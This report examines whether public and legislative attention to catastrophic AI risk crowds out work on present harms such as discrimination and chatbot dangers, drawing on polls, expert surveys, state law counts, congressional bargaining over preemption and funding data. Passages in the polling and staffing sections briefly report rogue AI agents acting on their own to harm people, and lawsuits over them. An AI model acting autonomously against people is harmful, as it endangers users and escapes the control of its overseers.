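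| Category | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

The category closest to AI catastrophe covers safety failures, including AI that escapes control. It appeared in 20.0 per cent of US articles and 21.4 per cent of Israeli ones, the two highest shares. But it also includes ordinary unreliability, so stories about losing control of AI must have been rarer. Some stories about malicious use also concern weapons. Even so, present harms seem to have received most of the coverage while *Nature* and others were complaining.

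Political differences between US outlets only partly fit the distraction claim. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for left-wing ones, but they often meant something different by discrimination. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety failures, right-wing outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, and left-wing outlets on guardrails that users could easily break.

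Harms from relying too much on AI, including the loss of human contact, received the least coverage in every country. These are close to the harms at issue in the chatbot lawsuits. Extinction stories probably don't explain this neglect, since discrimination and job losses received so much coverage over the same years.

The study can't settle the question, because it combines nearly three years of articles. It also leaves out articles behind paywalls. A better test would examine whether coverage of discrimination fell in the weeks when warnings of catastrophe peaked.

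Google searches allow a rough before-and-after comparison for 2023, when the pause letter and a statement signed by leading AI scientists made extinction a common topic. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after those warnings than between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. In a simple statistical model, each large rise in searches about existential risk was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright, slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League (a group that campaigns against biased AI), and no clear change for most other topics. This evidence is weak because the model can't fully separate the effect of the warnings from ChatGPT's popularity.

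Critics of present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during those months, and their organisations kept receiving money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after granting it $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to change their priorities, so the grants are mainly evidence that the warnings didn't cause an immediate collapse in funding. All of this evidence is old, and public concern about catastrophe was far more widespread by 2026.

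### Opinion polls before and after September 2026

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that worry about human extinction from AI rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

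Concern about jobs didn't fall in the meantime. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. According to YouGov, 35 per cent of workers were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI in July 2023, and 34 per cent in August 2024. If extinction warnings were displacing everyday worries, these figures should have fallen, unless something else was raising them. AI systems became much better at office work over the same period, which may well have had that effect.

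Warnings about rogue AI agents greatly increased public alarm in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they were also concerned about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll that began the same day, found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

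The most useful comparison is a poll from the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives, a share little changed since March. People therefore didn't become noticeably calmer about everyday AI while they were hearing about rogue agents. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. But human misuse could mean anything from a deepfake to a biological weapon, so the answer doesn't show that people put present harms first.

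None of these polls recorded the same people's views on bias, privacy or deepfakes both before and after September, so they could have missed a small shift away from those subjects.

### Which warnings move people

The distraction claim depends on catastrophic risks attracting public attention, but they don't seem to attract much among voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. About 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten left AI off their list. The September alarm may have changed this.

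People also report more concern about less dramatic dangers. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 41 per cent about technology ending the human race. Travis M. compared 16 worries about AI in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations and two other organisations, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. But the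 test measured how people reacted to messages, not whether they later voted differently or wrote to a legislator.

The paper recommends using everyday concerns to create political demand for rules that reduce AI's wider dangers. If campaigners follow this advice, worry about present harms could build support for rules on catastrophic risk. Groups working on present harms might welcome the allies, or they might find that parents' fears about chatbots had helped pass a law on the computing power used to train AI that did not help their children.

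### Whether paying more attention to catastrophe would be a mistake

Even if warnings of catastrophe took some attention from present harms, that would be a problem only if present harms deserved it more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about this in late 2025. The panel judged 24 risks over three rounds using the *Delphi method*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

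The experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years from AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The average ratings for these ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. Assuming governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information.

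Those probabilities look very high partly because the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths or comparable damage to institutions. They are also averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an event that kills at least 800 million people by 2030.

The experts disagreed much more when each had to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth for severity, perhaps because the severity scale left out some of what worried the experts.

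Both sides can find support in the panel's answers. Power centralisation was one of the harms that Gebru and colleagues said the pause letter ignored, and the experts ranked it close to weapons. They also gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A campaign that warned only about a superintelligence escaping control would therefore miss much of what the panel feared. But the panel also ranked dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top, so following *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about future catastrophes would have left out some of the panel's most serious concerns.

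*Nature and the machines* argues that the journal *Nature* failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If *Nature* is wrong about catastrophe and people follow its advice, they may fail to prevent an enormous loss. If those who warn of catastrophe are wrong, they may have wasted time that could have gone to helping people AI was already harming. The first mistake could be far worse, but the second is easier to verify and has identifiable victims. How to weigh them depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which studies of public attention can't show.

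## Whether the two agendas compete for legislative time, staff and money

If rules on catastrophic risk hold back rules on present harms, the effect should be easiest to find in legislatures, agencies and budgets, where time, staff and money are limited. The record of 2025 and 2026 contains few clear cases. In the United States, the two agendas more often faced the same opponents than competed with each other. When politicians did favour one kind of rule, it was mostly child safety, which concerns a present harm.

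### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Work on one agenda slows when the same committee, agency or donor takes up the other | Both grow, and neither would have grown faster alone |
| Mutual support | Campaigners, evidence or legal tools from one agenda help the other | Each side ignores or opposes the other's bills |
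| Shared opponent | Both agendas stall, and the same people stop them | People who block one agenda help to pass the other |
| Bargaining | Negotiators offer progress on one agenda in return for concessions on the other | Bills pass or fail separately |

More than one of these explanations can be right. Bargaining resembles displacement because one side loses while the other gains, but it doesn't depend on a shortage of time, staff or money. Even with unlimited time and more staff, legislators could still give up a discrimination law to win votes for a frontier AI law.

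Displacement is the hardest of the four to prove because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a state passes five laws on present harms one year and seven the next, when it also works on a frontier bill. If similar states without a frontier bill went from five to nine, the bill may have displaced two laws even though the state's total rose. If they went from five to six, it probably displaced none.

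That comparison is hard to make with real states. California and New York, which passed the first frontier laws, are large and Democratic, and their legislatures sit for much of the year, so they would probably pass more AI laws than most states anyway. Records of how committee staff divided their hours would be better evidence, but legislatures don't normally publish them.

### What the counts of state laws can prove

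States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts these laws every year. Fourteen of the new laws dealt with companion chatbots or similar systems, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to adopting a full safety law for frontier models. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York laws. Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

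The total has risen since. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier law in July, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a large batch of bills in September, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Two of these bills set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and another requires companion-chatbot operators to undergo outside child-safety audits. On 30 September Newsom signed 13 more AI bills, including one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Adding these 16 California laws and the Illinois law to Brennen's count gives at least 126, if the university's researchers would classify them all as AI laws. The 2025 total was 159, according to Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*.

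Other year-end sources don't give a full total. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI bills, but gives no number of laws. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still named only three states with frontier-safety laws.

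States have passed three frontier laws and scores of laws on other subjects, so catastrophic risk does not appear to dominate state legislatures. But these counts don't measure the work each law took, and one disputed frontier bill might occupy more staff than ten uncontroversial chatbot bills. States also need fewer frontier laws, because California's covers the few relevant companies wherever their customers live, whereas a state's discrimination law mainly protects its own residents.

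The numbers also depend on definitions, so a difference of a few laws from one year to the next means little. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with such laws by September. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, which leaves ten states with new laws, compared with the fourteen new laws Brennen found. Counts of bills vary as well. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, lists close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, while Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 in 37.

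The evidence from Colorado and New York doesn't fit well with the idea that frontier-safety laws displaced broad discrimination rules. Those rules are still the best candidate for displacement, because they failed while frontier laws were spreading. But Colorado repealed its discrimination law without having a frontier-safety law. New York has a frontier law, and its Senate still passed a Colorado-style discrimination bill in 2026, Engine reports. If frontier laws were displacing discrimination rules, we would expect something closer to the opposite, though two states can't settle the matter.

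Opposition from the Trump administration explains more. Dozens of comprehensive discrimination bills all failed in 2025, which Brennen and colleagues attribute partly to the administration's hostility to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado. The administration also opposed state frontier laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that it defended its plan for a single federal standard by citing "woke" state laws such as Colorado's discrimination act and New York's RAISE Act, although the two address quite different dangers.

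Brennen and colleagues think the administration's push to stop states from enforcing AI laws "appears to have kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. Still, fewer states had passed AI laws by mid-2026 than a year earlier (29 compared with 39). Federal pressure may partly explain the drop, but some legislatures also don't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years, and Brennen found no simple link to which party ran a state.

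### Senator Cruz's three decisions

In the summer of 2026 Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI *markup*, a meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them. Stan reports that Cruz said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. This is the most direct statement from any of the politicians involved that one agenda displaced the other. The committee postponed work on catastrophic risk to spend time on a present harm, the reverse of the usual complaint that catastrophic risk takes time from present harms.

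Cruz's explanation may be incomplete, since a chairman who lacks the votes for a bill has an incentive to say he is busy with something more popular. In late September, Cruz gave a different reason for the delay, telling Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". An extra week of committee time wouldn't necessarily have produced that agreement.

The House of Representatives also left legislative time unused. As rogue AI agents dominated the news in September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House instead left early and planned to return only after the November elections. Time was short because members wanted to campaign,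 so giving up a frontier AI bill wouldn't have led to a hearing on hiring software.

Cruz then blocked two bills on consecutive days. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The next day his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn tried the same procedure for the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over AI-generated imitations of their voice or likeness. Cruz objected again, saying that the bill raised free-speech problems and might apply to satire (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

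Cruz's two objections are much better evidence that the agendas share an opponent than that the Senate is short of time. Unanimous consent exists to save time, and letting both bills through would have been quicker than arguing about them. But Cruz doesn't consistently oppose rules on present harms. He had voted for the NO FAKES Act in committee, told Blackburn he was happy to work with her, and wrote the Take It Down Act, which he described as the only major AI law of the current Congress. Senators who object to fast passage may also be seeking changes or protecting their committee's control over a subject.

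The Congress elected in November will provide a better test. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January. If Republican committee leaders were the main obstacle, bills on both agendas should start to leave committee in 2027, though President Trump could still veto them. If time is the main limit, one agenda should advance while the other waits.

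A special committee on AI would give Congress more staff and hearing time for the subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule one out in October. But Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some Democrats about to lead existing committees were campaigning against one because it could take subjects away from their committees. This dispute is about who handles AI rather than which AI harms to address first.

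### What negotiators offered in exchange for preemption

In most of the AI bargains of 2025 and 2026, the industry's allies wanted preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. In mid-2025 Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version of a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, with exceptions meant to protect children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the deal when campaigners objected that the exceptions were too weak, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Engine reports that an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed.

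Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. Because a president can't override state laws by order alone, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' federal broadband money, and directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft was to exempt state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure, but the order included no such exemption for laws on discrimination or frontier safety.

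The president's order therefore protected laws on one politically popular present harm, child safety, but left laws on another present harm exposed along with those on catastrophic risk. Legislators seem to have noticed the exemption. Brennen lists 14 states that passed chatbot laws in 2026, eight controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats, whereas in 2025 only two Democratic states had passed one. Brennen thinks the exemption may have made states less afraid to act, but that child safety would probably have attracted a lot of attention anyway. Several deaths and lawsuits had already made chatbots a national issue.

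The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act offered a more explicit trade. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released it in 2026 as a *discussion draft*, a text for comment not yet introduced as a bill. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

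*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) examines what each side would get. Campaigners on catastrophic risk would lose the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws but gain a stronger federal system, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock points out that xAI can satisfy California's law with a framework that describes its practices only superficially.

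Campaigners on present harms would get much less. The draft contained no child-safety provisions, according to Bullock, and it would almost certainly override Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would probably also override Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions.

The draft's effect on chatbot laws is uncertain. It protects state rules on what companies do after deployment, but Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only federal law could do. A state could probably still require chatbot companies to remind children to take breaks, since they can add reminders to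 a finished product. A ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm would be more likely to be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

Bullock works on catastrophic risk and calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks Congress should reject it as written, for two reasons. Trading away laws that parents support would turn a powerful group against the bill, and preemption would also block stronger frontier laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. Bullock would accept a narrower trade in which federal frontier rules replaced only state frontier rules, and expects that many child-safety advocates would then drop their opposition.

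Later proposals kept preemption but offered different things in exchange. The Senate draft from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune would pair preemption with a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reports. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, including California's SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After safety advocates criticised the bill, an Anthropic executive said the company would revise the preemption language. Another proposed package offered the NO FAKES Act and children's online safety measures in exchange for preemption. Cruz told Trump that this package had no realistic path through the Senate, Raw Story reports, citing Politico.

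The documentary evidence is stronger for bargaining between the two agendas than for one displacing the other, because the drafts contain the trades. None of these trades has become law, so neither agenda has yet gained or lost a statute through one. The proposals also show that either agenda can be traded away.

### Shared campaigns

Groups that work mainly on present harms have sometimes taken up the other agenda. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 public-interest organisations, including Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, urged Congress that month to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, later joined the November suit to halt frontier development. A joint letter takes little staff time, but a lawsuit takes lawyers away from other work, and the plaintiffs say they diverted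 resources to deal with the companies' models. The suit is therefore evidence that the two agendas support each other. If the plaintiffs' statement is true, it is also evidence that work on one displaces a small amount of work on the other.

Legal tools can also move from one agenda to the other. Independent audits were a prominent part of New York City's hiring law and then of Illinois's frontier law, and California now requires them for companion chatbots. Connecticut put its protections for frontier whistleblowers in the same act as rules on chatbots and young people's safety. Combining subjects in one bill can save committee time and attract more votes, though it gives opponents more reasons to vote no.

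### How the British and American institutes changed

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

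US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained about "censorship and regulations" and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Wired* had reported in March that the institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guidance on AI risk.

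Of all the evidence on staff, these changes come closest to what critics of the catastrophic-risk agenda feared. Both governments kept work on weapons and cyberattacks and moved away from bias. But this counts as displacement only if they cut work on bias to free staff for work on weapons, which seems unlikely in the American case. The administration disliked work on bias for political reasons and would probably have cut it even if nobody had worried about biological weapons. It also removed the word "safety" along with "fairness".

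The British case is harder to judge. The government did not say how many people had worked on bias or where they went, and it added staff for some present harms at the same time. It may have dropped the work on bias to narrow an overstretched remit or to please the US government and the AI industry, and only the first would count as displacement.

The American centre has since moved further towards frontier models. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress provided up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise ten times that amount, $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the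 money each year.

Some senior officials now have to divide their time between the agendas. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Take It Down Act, and in October he became a vice-chair of Trump's new task force on AI risks and opportunities. State attorneys general who are suing OpenAI over rogue agents also enforce chatbot laws. Within these offices, work on one agenda will probably take some investigators' time away from the other. How much time depends on whether legislators fund more investigators. Neither the commission nor the states publish staff hours by type of AI harm.

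### Who pays for each agenda

Foundations and political donors have announced large sums for AI policy, but few announcements exactly match the division between present harms and catastrophic risk.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | About $46 million in the year | AI safety, mainly catastrophic risk |
| November 2023 | Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | More than $200 million | AI in the public interest, including rights, democracy and work |
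| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | Technical research on AI safety |
| October 2025 | Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political committee | $125 million raised, by its own account | Candidates who favour light national rules |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, to the group Public First Action | $20 million | Support for AI safeguards |

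Foundations don't appear to be dividing a fixed sum, with money for one agenda taken from the other. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, and its members announced it more than two years after extinction warnings became common. The donors are largely different. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was never a leading funder of work on algorithmic bias. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find foundations that cut grants on present harms and gave the money to work on catastrophes. Announced totals don't show whether that happened, and they may include grants the foundations would have made anyway.

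Philanthropy can influence legislative staff more directly. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics worried that the fellows would steer legislators towards distant catastrophes, while Horizon denied promoting a particular agenda. An office that gets a free adviser has more staff time in total, so it needn't spend less time on present harms. But an office with one AI specialist will probably hear most about the subjects that person knows best.

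In elections, the bigger contest has been between supporters and opponents of regulation. Early donors to the super PAC Leading the Future included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, but it also opposes a "patchwork" of state AI laws, which would include many rules on present harms. Its reported fundraising total for 2025 was about six times Anthropic's donation to the other side. These figures predate the main part of the 2026 campaign and leave out other donors, so they don't show the final balance.

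Lobbying reports are even less help in working out how much money goes to each agenda. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. US law requires companies to list the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. A company could list child safety and frontier models in the same report after spending nearly all the money on one of them.

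### Researchers who rarely write together

The two research communities have less chance to help each other if they share few people. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which the paper associates with advanced systems and existential risk, or AI ethics, which it associates with bias and other present harms. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

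The 80 per cent figure has to be compared with what chance would produce. If the two groups were equally large and researchers chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would stay within a group. If one group had 80 per cent of the researchers, the share would be 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²), even if nobody avoided the other group. Researchers also tend to work with colleagues who use the same methods. The study is good evidence that the communities are separate and that a few people connect them, but they could be separate without competing for money.

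In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Papers on safety, broadly defined, grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from roughly 9 to 12 per cent of the total. False information and discrimination were the most common subjects, and substantially fewer papers covered malicious use, which includes weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison leaves out research on losing control of AI, so it understates work on catastrophic risk, but it gives no sign that such work has pushed research on discrimination out of the field.

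The subject Chalkidis and Søgaard found most neglected is also a present harm. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. They suggest several reasons, including that companies concentrate on harms the law already covers and that researchers prefer problems they can measure in a single answer. They acknowledge that these reasons rest heavily on their own perceptions. If they are right about the law's influence, the new chatbot statutes should lead to more research on these harms over the next few years.
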